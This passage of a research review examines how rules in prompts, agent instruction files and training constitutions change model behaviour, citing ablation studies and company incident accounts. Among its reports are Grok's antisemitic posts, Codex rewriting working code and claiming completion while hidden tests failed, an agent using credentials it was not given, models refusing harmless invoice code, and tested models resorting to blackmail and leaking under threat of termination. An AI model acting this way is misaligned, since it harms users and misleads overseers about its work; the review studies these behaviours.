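| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

This decline is steeper than it would be if each rule failed independently at a constant rate. If Claude Sonnet 5 had satisfied each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, it would have met all 40 about 77% of the time instead of 24%. The added rules were also easier than the five fixed ones, so the true shortfall is probably larger.

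Vasileva's rules were harder still, and included exact word counts and sentences of steadily increasing length. Models satisfied only about 72% of the rules even when they were tested one rule at a time. The rate at which models met every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

GPT-5.5 fails with seven rules in one test and does well with thousands in another. This is partly because Arize reports the share of individual rules followed, but the type of rule also matters. In Vasileva's test, compliance with paragraph counts was 100% when that was the only rule but 40% across all prompts, while compliance with required words fell only from 98% to 80%. Tests of word inclusion, such as Arize's, are therefore weak evidence of how many structural rules a model can follow.

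Some of the measured limit comes from the cap on output length rather than from the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its cap from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because the lower cap had cut off its answers.

Rules seem to interfere with each other less when they apply to different parts of the output. In *LIFT* (2026), which attaches rules to particular sections of a document, adding rules to other sections hardly affected the newest models. With each step up in density, performance fell by almost nothing for Kimi K3, about 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1.5% for GPT-5.5, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. On tasks that weren't divided into sections, adding rules did make the newest models perform worse. A long prompt may therefore be less of a problem if only a few of its rules apply to any one passage.

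### Limited capacity or growing conflict

One explanation for the decline is that a model can only apply so many rules at once, even when they are compatible. Another is that longer prompts have many more chances to contain two rules that are hard to satisfy together, since 10 rules form 45 pairs and 80 rules form 3,160.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, developed a score for such conflicts. They took prompts with up to ten rules, gave a model each pair of rules separately, and recorded how often a reply broke at least one of the two. For a prompt with n rules:

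**conflict score = sum of the failure rates over all ordered pairs / n**

The average score rose with the number of rules as compliance fell, which they took as evidence that conflict explains part of the decline. But each rule belongs to n − 1 pairs, so the score would rise even if every pair were equally difficult. Dividing by n − 1 removes the increase:

| Rules in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
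|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by n − 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The score also counts failures unrelated to conflict. Llama 3.3 70B followed about 88% of rules when it was given two. If those failures were independent, it would break at least one rule in about 23% of replies (1 − 0.88²), which is almost exactly the average score per pair. Real contradictions also raise the score, which was 18% higher when Elder and colleagues stopped filtering them out. But the score's growth is weak evidence that conflict causes the decline.

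A single case in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) is more convincing. GPT-5-mini received eight rules and obeyed the one that asked for JSON, a structured data format. That made it impossible to satisfy four others, which depended on text formatting or letter case, so even a model with unlimited capacity could not have followed all eight.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* attributes the decline to interference of this kind, but Vasileva argues against it. If two rules competed, following one should make the model more likely to break the other, giving a negative correlation. Across 601 pairs, the average correlation was slightly positive (+0.067), and only one pair stood out as negative. However, Vasileva's software had already rejected combinations that were impossible to satisfy, including about 98% of those with 12 rules, so the result applies to prompts whose obvious conflicts an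 editor has already removed. The near-zero correlation also doesn't explain why the per-rule rate fell from about 72% with one rule to about 30% with 12.

The cleanest evidence for limited capacity comes from *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), which used rules that can't conflict. The model had to reproduce a meaningless text while replacing certain words with others, so each word had exactly one correct outcome. GPT-4o mini made 642,430 of these decisions over 2,958 requests. It could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The load depends on how often rules apply as well as how many there are. By analogy, a clause about a rare kind of request may take up less of a model's capacity than one that applies to every sentence, although word replacement is very different from ordinary instructions.

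These capacities aren't fixed properties of a model. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), a follow-up with seven models, estimated GPT-4o mini's capacity at 36.4 rules, using a standard of only 50% correct. This more lenient standard should give a higher capacity than the earlier estimate of 37 or 38, so the two estimates must depend on different test conditions or statistical assumptions. All seven models followed the rules less reliably later in an answer, although GPT-4.1 mini kept following them longer than the others.

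Both explanations seem to be right, and an editor can test which applies to a given pair of rules. If each rule works alone but the two fail together in an otherwise empty prompt, they conflict, and one needs rewording or an exception. If the pair works in that short prompt but fails in the full one, shortening the rule list or splitting the task is more likely to help.

### Order, headings, format and repetition

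The order of rules in a short list hardly matters. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 rules and found a negligible relationship between a rule's position and compliance, and Elder and colleagues found no consistent pattern with up to ten. Order can matter in longer lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found a bias toward earlier rules, which, according to Kutomanov's survey of the field, was strongest at 150 to 200 rules and faded at the highest densities. The direction of the bias can also depend on the model. In an older test described in the same survey, GPT-4 more often included required words from early in the list, while Llama 3 8B more often included later ones.

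*Prompt Design at Scale* tested the same rules written as markdown (with headings and bullets), plain text, prose and a table. No model did reliably better with markdown than with plain text, and at 160 rules Qwen 35B's per-rule rate was 4.8 points higher with plain text. The markdown version changed several features at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of headings.

Format generally had small effects, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception. With 40 rules, prose lowered its per-rule rate by 18.1 points compared with plain text. Many of the affected replies contained a fragment of what looked like the model's internal rule checking instead of an essay. A format can therefore cause a malfunction in one model that tests on other models would miss.

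Repeating instructions has better support. Kutomanov's survey describes a 2024 benchmark, MMMT-IF, in which requirements accumulated over a conversation about images. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The benefit could come from position, since the repeated text was closer to the reply. By contrast, simply doubling a prompt's length made little difference in the length-matched control described earlier.

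Telling a model to plan before writing didn't help in Vasileva's test. Telling it to check and revise its answer raised the all-met rate by 11.5 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 on GPT-5.5, but not at all on Claude Opus 4.7. Elder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write several revisions and used a model judge to choose one, which raised the per-rule rate from 66% to 70% with ten rules. A perfect judge would have raised it to about 75%, which means much of the remaining benefit depended on picking the best revision.

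### One rule in a longer instruction file

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether the structure of an instruction file affects compliance with a single rule. The study ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two software projects. The rule told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so the compliance rate is effectively the clause effect, as with the similar `# @tracked` rule described earlier.

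The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied four features of the files:

| Feature | Levels | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length in lines | 25, 100, 250, 500 | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, one-quarter down, middle, three-quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

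None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither were the three interactions that McMillan tested. McMillan's Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and one without, favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for the contradictory rule. The evidence for no effect is weaker for position and the number of files, which could still have effects of up to about 6 points.

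These results are compatible with the studies that found steep declines. McMillan lengthened the file with typical project notes, many of which may not have affected how the agent wrote a function, and scored compliance with only one simple rule. The experiment shows that an agent can still follow this rule with 500 lines of text around it, but it didn't test whether an agent would follow 500 lines of rules.

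The task affected compliance much more than the file did. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button component, 71.3% when it built an analytics dashboard and 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Someone who tested the rule only on small new components would overestimate compliance on the other two tasks.

### Drift within a session

Compliance also fell as the agent worked, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, 70% compliance on the first function would fall to about 57% on the eleventh. The trend also appeared on the second project and on Claude Opus 4.6, but McMillan noticed it while analyzing the data and hadn't planned to test it.

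The decline varied widely by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function on the dashboard and 4.5% on the sidebar, while a task to add user logins showed no overall downward trend. The decline also wasn't always gradual. About two-thirds of the sessions with an instruction file had at least one omission, and the first typically came at the fourth function. After that, the agent still followed the rule some of the time, adding the comment to 55% of functions.

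Part of the pattern comes from the kind of code the agent wrote at each stage. Compliance stayed high in page and layout files throughout. But on the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the middle of the session and 14% near the end. A change in the mix of file types can't explain that drop, although later components may have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

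McMillan gave the agent a single request per session, so the study can't show what happens when a user keeps sending messages. Other tests suggest that drift also occurs over multi-turn conversations. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that Kutomanov's survey describes, compliance fell by more than 11% over 50 turns with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. When a constraint was replaced partway through, compliance returned to its initial level but then declined faster than before.

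## What happens when lines are removed from the prompts of working products?

Researchers wrote most of the prompts discussed so far for experiments. A working product's prompt has usually grown over many releases, and the people who maintain it may no longer know which lines matter. Anthropic and xAI have published accounts of removing lines from such prompts. The accounts give less detail than a research paper, but they cover prompts from products that many people use.

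### A line that passed weeks of tests

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes were responsible, including a new line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, which was about to launch, tended to write a lot. The line told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

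Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no drop on the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. On one evaluation, the line lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

More runs of the original evaluations might not have revealed the problem, because those tasks may not have depended on the text that the line restricted. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limit may have cut text in which the model worked out its next step. The exception for detailed tasks didn't apply to that text, because it covered only final responses. Anthropic doesn't report testing this explanation.

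The post gives no number of runs or confidence interval, and it's unclear whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the score. A drop this small is hard to tell from noise without thousands of runs, especially when a company tests many lines on many evaluations. A drop on two models makes chance less likely, although both results come from the same evaluation. Anthropic also says the line lowered performance "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might be harmless in a different version of the prompt.

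Users could hardly have identified the line themselves. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, and a bug released on March 26 kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. These two changes and the prompt line affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will release changes that could reduce the model's intelligence more gradually.

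### Removing four-fifths of a prompt

Three months later, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) described a much larger removal. The company had shortened Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newest models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

One removed rule covered comments in code. The old prompt told the model to "default to writing no comments", limited any comment to one short line, and banned planning documents unless the user asked for them. The new prompt tells it to "write code that reads like the surrounding code" and to match how heavily that code is commented. The two rules are nearly opposite in a heavily commented project, and an empty project gives the model nothing to match.

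Anthropic had introduced the old rule because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. Other companies had the same problem. In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (February 2026), Breunig compared six coding agents' prompts and found instructions against unnecessary comments in those of Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini. But the old rule was wrong for some requests, and it could clash with other instructions. In its transcripts, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder.

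Anthropic replaced some of the removed lines, as it did with the comment rule, and moved others. Instructions for code review and verification went into skills, which are files the agent loads when it needs them. Instructions for using tools, which the old prompt sometimes repeated, now appear only in the tools' descriptions. An agent can still read text that has moved, so the evaluations tested a reorganized prompt as well as a shorter one. The removal therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of the old prompt had no effect.

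The result also depends on the model. In Willison's (2026) interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu said that only the most capable models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. She also described rules that were right only about 90% of the time. For example, an instruction to verify every change to a web page made little sense when the user only wanted to replace a few words.

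In guidance for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, OpenAI says leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding evaluations and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI doesn't say in the quoted passage which lines made the difference.

### What coding evaluations leave out

Wu said the team mainly optimizes for capability, meaning whether Claude, given a complete task and the full codebase, makes the right decisions, fixes the bugs and passes the tests. Comments don't affect whether code passes a test, so the old comment rule could have changed nearly every file Claude wrote without changing its score. To measure the rule's effect, Anthropic would need to count comments in code written with the old rule, the new rule and neither. It has published no such count.

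Users also care about how an agent behaves while it works. Wu gave the examples of Claude Code telling people it was time to sleep, or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. The team is building evaluations for such behavior, but she said they don't yet cover everything.

Rare accidents are even harder to measure. According to Anthropic, some of the old prompt's strong guidance was meant to avoid worst-case outcomes such as deleted files. If removing a rule caused one such accident in every 1,000 sessions, there would be a 61% chance that a 500-session test included none. The 25-word limit had also passed weeks of testing, so a finding of "no measurable loss" depends heavily on what the company measured.

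Searching for failures can reveal problems that a fixed set of coding tasks would miss. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SURF, a tool that writes varied requests, has a model judge the replies for a chosen kind of failure, and then combines features of the worst cases into new requests. Its searches showed that models sometimes apply a learned behavior in the wrong place. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for code to handle invoices and vouchers, apparently because of the financial vocabulary.

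Murray and colleagues argue that such habits come from accidental patterns in separate blocks of training data, each meant to teach one behavior. Of the 75 requests that the search kept for each model, 52% made Haiku 4.5 contradict the user without good reason, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the tool had searched for failures, but most of the failures recurred when the researchers reworded the requests. Sending requests like these with and without a product's system prompt can show whether the prompt corrects a habit, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

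### Which lines caused Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the chatbot's instructions, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It named three "operative lines":

- Grok was told "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
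- Grok was told to "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- Grok was told to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had already said.

According to the statement, these lines sometimes led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread. The second and third lines could appear in the prompt of almost any social media assistant. Someone checking the prompt for dangerous instructions might easily have missed them, which is a good reason to test lines as well as read them.

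The statement contains no figures on how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line, and it doesn't say whether xAI removed the lines separately or together. We therefore can't tell whether one line was enough to cause the posts or all three were necessary.

Press reports pointed to a different line, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) cited reporting by The Verge that xAI had added the line to Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend. The antisemitic posts followed within days.

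The timing is suggestive, but Elon Musk had also announced on July 4 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", so the prompt may not have been the only thing that changed. An ablation is better evidence in principle, but the public has only xAI's summary of this one, and it doesn't rule out that a fourth line contributed along with the three it identified. The two explanations also overlap, since one of xAI's three lines concerns political correctness.

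After the incident, the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if they had good empirical support, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If the posts stopped while that permission remained, the permission probably wasn't enough to cause them by itself. But xAI also told Grok to avoid engaging with users who tried to provoke it, and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, so a before-and-after comparison can't confirm this. Testing every combination of the four lines on the original threads would need only 16 versions of the prompt.

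### Instruction files, task success and cost

A developer can test an instruction file by deleting it and rerunning the same tasks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four combinations of agent and model. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction file, and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. They also had each agent generate its own file for both sets.

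| File, compared with no file | Change in success (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, popular projects | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Agent-written, lesser-known projects | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4 | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own (p = 0.038). These results don't rule out a real gain of a few points from a well-written file.

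The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may exist because projects that use uv are more likely to mention it. But the agents also used more project-specific tools when they had a file than when they did the same tasks without one.

The agents also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens, depending on the tasks and who wrote the file. GPT-5.1 mini sometimes searched for the instruction file and read it several times, although the text was already in its context. Project overviews, which many guides recommend, didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

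*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found the opposite effect on efficiency, with shorter running times and fewer output tokens when a file was present. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to resolve the disagreement by testing two agents on the same projects. The study used 17 tasks from three Python projects, with three runs per condition, though only Codex attempted two of the tasks. After exclusions, 288 runs remained. One condition placed the whole file in the prompt, and another let the agent open shorter reference pages on demand.

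| Information about the project | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole instruction file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri reports that equivalence tests bounded the differences below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These bounds are less reassuring than they seem because, on most tasks, an agent always passed or always failed, whatever information it had. These tasks contribute a difference of zero, which narrows the interval but provides little evidence about tasks where a file could change the result. In Khatri's simulation, a study of this size detected a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

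To find out why the files didn't help, Khatri examined runs that failed only one to four tests. In one, the agent built an entire code optimization but introduced a bug. In another, it renewed a login token only after a request had failed, when the task required renewing it in advance. A file of project conventions would not have fixed either mistake, so Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In 36 further runs on two of these near misses, neither form of context raised the success rate. This explanation is reasonable for ordinary files and tasks, but it doesn't rule out a benefit when a task depends on a fact the agent can't discover from the code.

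One file, containing a warning that the project's full test suite took over 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67 and finished about a quarter sooner. Only five tasks came from that project, and the time saving was not statistically significant.

Other research has found that rules can help. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a study in which explicit prohibitions were the only rules that improved performance by themselves. Randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules that people had selected, which suggests that some of the benefit didn't come from what the rules said.

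### How a file can change choices but not success

A file can affect the success rate only by turning failures into passes or passes into failures:

**change in success rate = share of tasks rescued − share of tasks broken**

Many instructions concern choices that do neither. If a program works whether it reports progress with Python's print function or its logging module, a rule about which to use can change every file without affecting the test results.

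Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, directly measured whether agents follow the instruction file or the existing code when the two conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the code used another, as happens when a team changes its code and forgets to update the file. Each agent added a feature that involved four or five of these conflicts. Across the projects, each convention appeared sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code, so a general preference for one convention, such as logging, couldn't explain the results.

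Without further guidance, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. Under this instruction, when documentation and code disagreed, the agent was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency. With the sentence added, 91.4% of choices followed the code.

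| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

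For Claude Code, the sentence shifted choices by 87 points but did not change test results, so a study that measured only task success would have missed its effect.

Without the sentence, Claude Code noticed the conflict in almost every run but treated the code as wrong. Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, since the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code as lower-ranking tool output. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by delivering the same file as tool output. An agent might also reasonably assume that a team wrote a new rule to move away from its old code. If that assumption is right, the added sentence would make the agent do the wrong thing, but the experiment included only projects where the file was out of date.

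In its new comment rule, Anthropic also tells Claude Code to match the surrounding code. Xu and Wu may have tested a version without that line, since Anthropic uses different prompts for different models. If the line was there, it didn't stop the agent from following an outdated project file.

Updating an outdated rule is a more obvious remedy than removing it. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 rule changes in open-source projects and found that the average compliance of project files rose from 49% to 72% afterwards. The study was observational, so the new wording may not have caused the whole rise. Developers may have corrected files themselves when they changed a rule, and they are most likely to change one when compliance is unusually low, so it might have risen anyway.

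Rules can also change how much code an agent writes. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) presents RuleEvolve, which automatically generates rules and keeps those that perform well. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, solutions averaged 12.7 lines with its rules, compared with 21.7 with human-written rules, while the pass rate stayed comparable at 99%. On a harder benchmark, GPT-5 mini's pass rate rose from 31% with human-written rules to 46% with RuleEvolve's.

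Replacing a whole system prompt can also change how an agent works. Breunig's post describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved software tasks with either Claude Code's system prompt or the one from OpenAI's Codex. With the Codex prompt, the model studied the documentation and code before implementing a solution once, while with the Claude Code prompt it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. The difference appeared on many tasks, but every combination of model and prompt solved all the tasks in the subset tested.

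The post concludes that the system prompt determines whether an agent reaches the limit of its model's ability. The experiment can't support that, because every combination succeeded on the test, so no prompt could do better than another. The experiment also replaced entire prompts, so it doesn't show which lines caused the change in method.

### When one line breaks the task

Some choices decide whether a task succeeds. In 20 runs of the experiment with outdated files, Codex rewrote the project's working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one of them, the agent had replaced a component that the tests needed to import.

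A rule doesn't have to be out of date to do this. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word file of rules for financial and healthcare software. A control condition used a file of about the same length with no checkable rules. The agents worked on small projects, and hidden tests checked the results:

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
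| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex's fall seems to come from one line requiring a unique key from the caller for any operation that might run twice, such as a payment, so that a repeated request has no further effect. Codex applied this to operations for which the task didn't specify a key, and the hidden tests failed because they never sent one. The other three agents gave priority to another line, which required them to implement exactly what the task specified.

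The explanation is well supported, although Dhuri didn't remove the line by itself and ran each agent only once per project and condition. Codex's messages mentioned the added requirement in all six projects where its score fell, and the neutral file rules out length as the cause. Codex's reading was defensible, because the file included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous.

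In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed, so its reports would not have alerted anyone to the failures. It had written tests based on its own reading of the rule, and those all passed.

A separate part of the study found a possible benefit that testing whether the code works would miss. The project contained an access token that the task didn't require, and the rules file now banned the agent from using credentials it hadn't been given. OpenCode used the token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the ban, no token that the agent found reached the service, although in one run it tried to use an administrator's token and a software filter blocked the request.

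## Which parts of a constitution shape a trained model?

A developer can test a clause of a constitution in the prompt like any other prompt text, by deleting it and running the same tasks again. But if the constitution is used only in training, its effect is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To measure a clause's effect, the developer then has to train one model with the clause and another without it.

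A leave-one-out test of ten clauses would take 11 training runs, and in practice several times as many, because two runs with the same constitution can produce models that behave differently. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) says it is hard to know what any one principle does because of the training required. Most experiments have therefore compared whole constitutions, and only a few come close to isolating a clause.

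### Specific and general principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to train a harmless assistant with feedback from a model instead of from people. In the first stage, a model criticizes and revises its own answers, then trains on the revisions. In the second stage, a feedback model reads a question, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices train a preference model that scores answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers.

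In the second stage, a principle can affect the assistant only by changing the feedback model's choices.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a general principle could replace specific ones. One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with four principles for each. The other set had nine variations on doing what is best for humanity. In the cleanest comparison, two preference models trained on the same questions and pairs of answers, so only the principles used to choose between answers differed.

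The general set did almost as well on some traits. It was weak on an AI's insistence on having its own identity, favoring the safer answer just under 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The general set did better than the specific one on ordinary harm, such as toxic or unethical replies, which the specific set had not targeted. The general set worked well on the five traits only with the largest preference model, at 175 billion parameters.

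The researchers also trained assistants with the general principles. One assistant, which also learned from human judgments of helpfulness, was nearly as harmless as an assistant trained on the earlier, more detailed constitution. Another, trained without those judgments, became evasive after about 250 steps. So the same principles can produce quite different assistants, depending on the rest of the training data.

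Kyrychenko and colleagues used a statistical method that groups overlapping principles to cut an existing constitution from 58 principles to 15. A model trained on the 15 still performed well on safety benchmarks and kept its ability in reasoning and mathematics. The 43 dropped principles were redundant as a group on those tests, but the result doesn't show that any one of them has no effect, because the remaining principles may overlap with it.

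Wording had opposite effects before and after training. When a feedback model chose between answers, its choices were closer to people's if the principles were framed positively ("most reliable") rather than negatively ("least unreliable"). After training, though, models followed the negatively framed principles better. A developer who selects principles by how well they match human preferences may therefore choose ones that the trained model doesn't follow well.

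### Documents first, then demonstrations

Demonstrations, which are conversations in which an assistant behaves as its constitution requires, often fit more than one principle. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a training stage to try to resolve this ambiguity. After pretraining on a huge body of general text, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its constitution and the reasons behind it, and only then on demonstrations.

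Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from a taste for affordable things, from favoring American products, or just from opinions about cheese. The researchers wrote one constitution that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by support for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each constitution, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

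The two models generalized differently. The first preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

The experiment suggests that an explanation in a constitution can decide what a model learns from an ambiguous example. To test that claim, we need to separate it from a simpler one, that documents praising America make a model more pro-American whatever examples follow. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did this on six models by calculating an interaction, as in a factorial design with two factors:

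**interaction = T(both) − T(documents only) − T(demonstrations only) + T(neither)**

T is how often the model expresses the value. The interaction was positive, with a 95% interval above zero, in 7 of 12 cases, though only marginally in one. It varied a lot between models. On Llama it was +16 points for the America documents and −4 for the affordability ones, while on Mistral Nemo it was +1 and +20. Baines and colleagues found much stronger evidence for the simpler effect. They didn't have all the original data and scoring code, and they trained each model only once. Still, their results make the cheese experiment look less general than it first seemed.

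The method did better on a more serious test. Li and colleagues wrote a constitution about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explained why fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then ran the fictional-company tests in which prohibitions in an agent's prompt had reduced blackmail and leaking without ending them. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions:

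| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, so the models had to apply what they learned to long tasks with tools. Baines and colleagues re-evaluated the released models and measured 3% and 11% for the last row, which largely confirms the result. With far more demonstrations, up to 80,000, Qwen3 came close to zero even without the documents, so the documents may matter most when good demonstrations are scarce.

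Neither study removed parts of this constitution, so the fall could come from the passage on termination, the one on impermanence, or the whole text.

### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of three constitutions that shared the same five core rules. The first stated the rules without explanation. The second explained the values and motivations behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

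Both longer constitutions reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. The researchers also measured policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Constitution | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is good evidence that giving reasons can have an effect that adding detail doesn't. Length can't explain the 10-point gap on Qwen2.5, since the two longer constitutions were equally long. The gap on Qwen3 is only 2 points because even the bare rules led to little misuse there.

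The comparison added reasons to all five rules at once, so it can't show which reasons helped or whether some rules didn't need them. The demonstrations also seem to have followed each constitution. If so, the reasons could have influenced the model through the example answers instead of the documents. Policy misuse describes how a model argues, so a low rate doesn't rule out harmful actions taken without such an argument. Li and colleagues call their comparison a first concrete example of studying constitutions by experiment, which fairly describes how much it can support.

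### Clauses without demonstrations

A long constitution always contains clauses that the demonstrations don't cover. Baines and colleagues tested what happens to such clauses in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. A seven-clause charter determines the right crew and doesn't mention cost. The training documents covered all seven clauses, but the demonstrations that followed used only five.

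The models followed those five clauses almost perfectly, but so did control models trained on unrelated documents, so the charter documents were redundant for these clauses. On the other two, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on Gemma 3 27B, but both models still often broke them.

Part of even this gain came from examples. Many of the documents worked through a particular assignment, and replacing these examples with general descriptions for the two clauses shrank the gain on both models. In a second setting, which used an invented version of the programming language Python, models trained on demonstrations of four rules followed four other, undemonstrated rules less often as training went on. Describing a rule in a constitution without giving examples anywhere may therefore have little effect on behavior.

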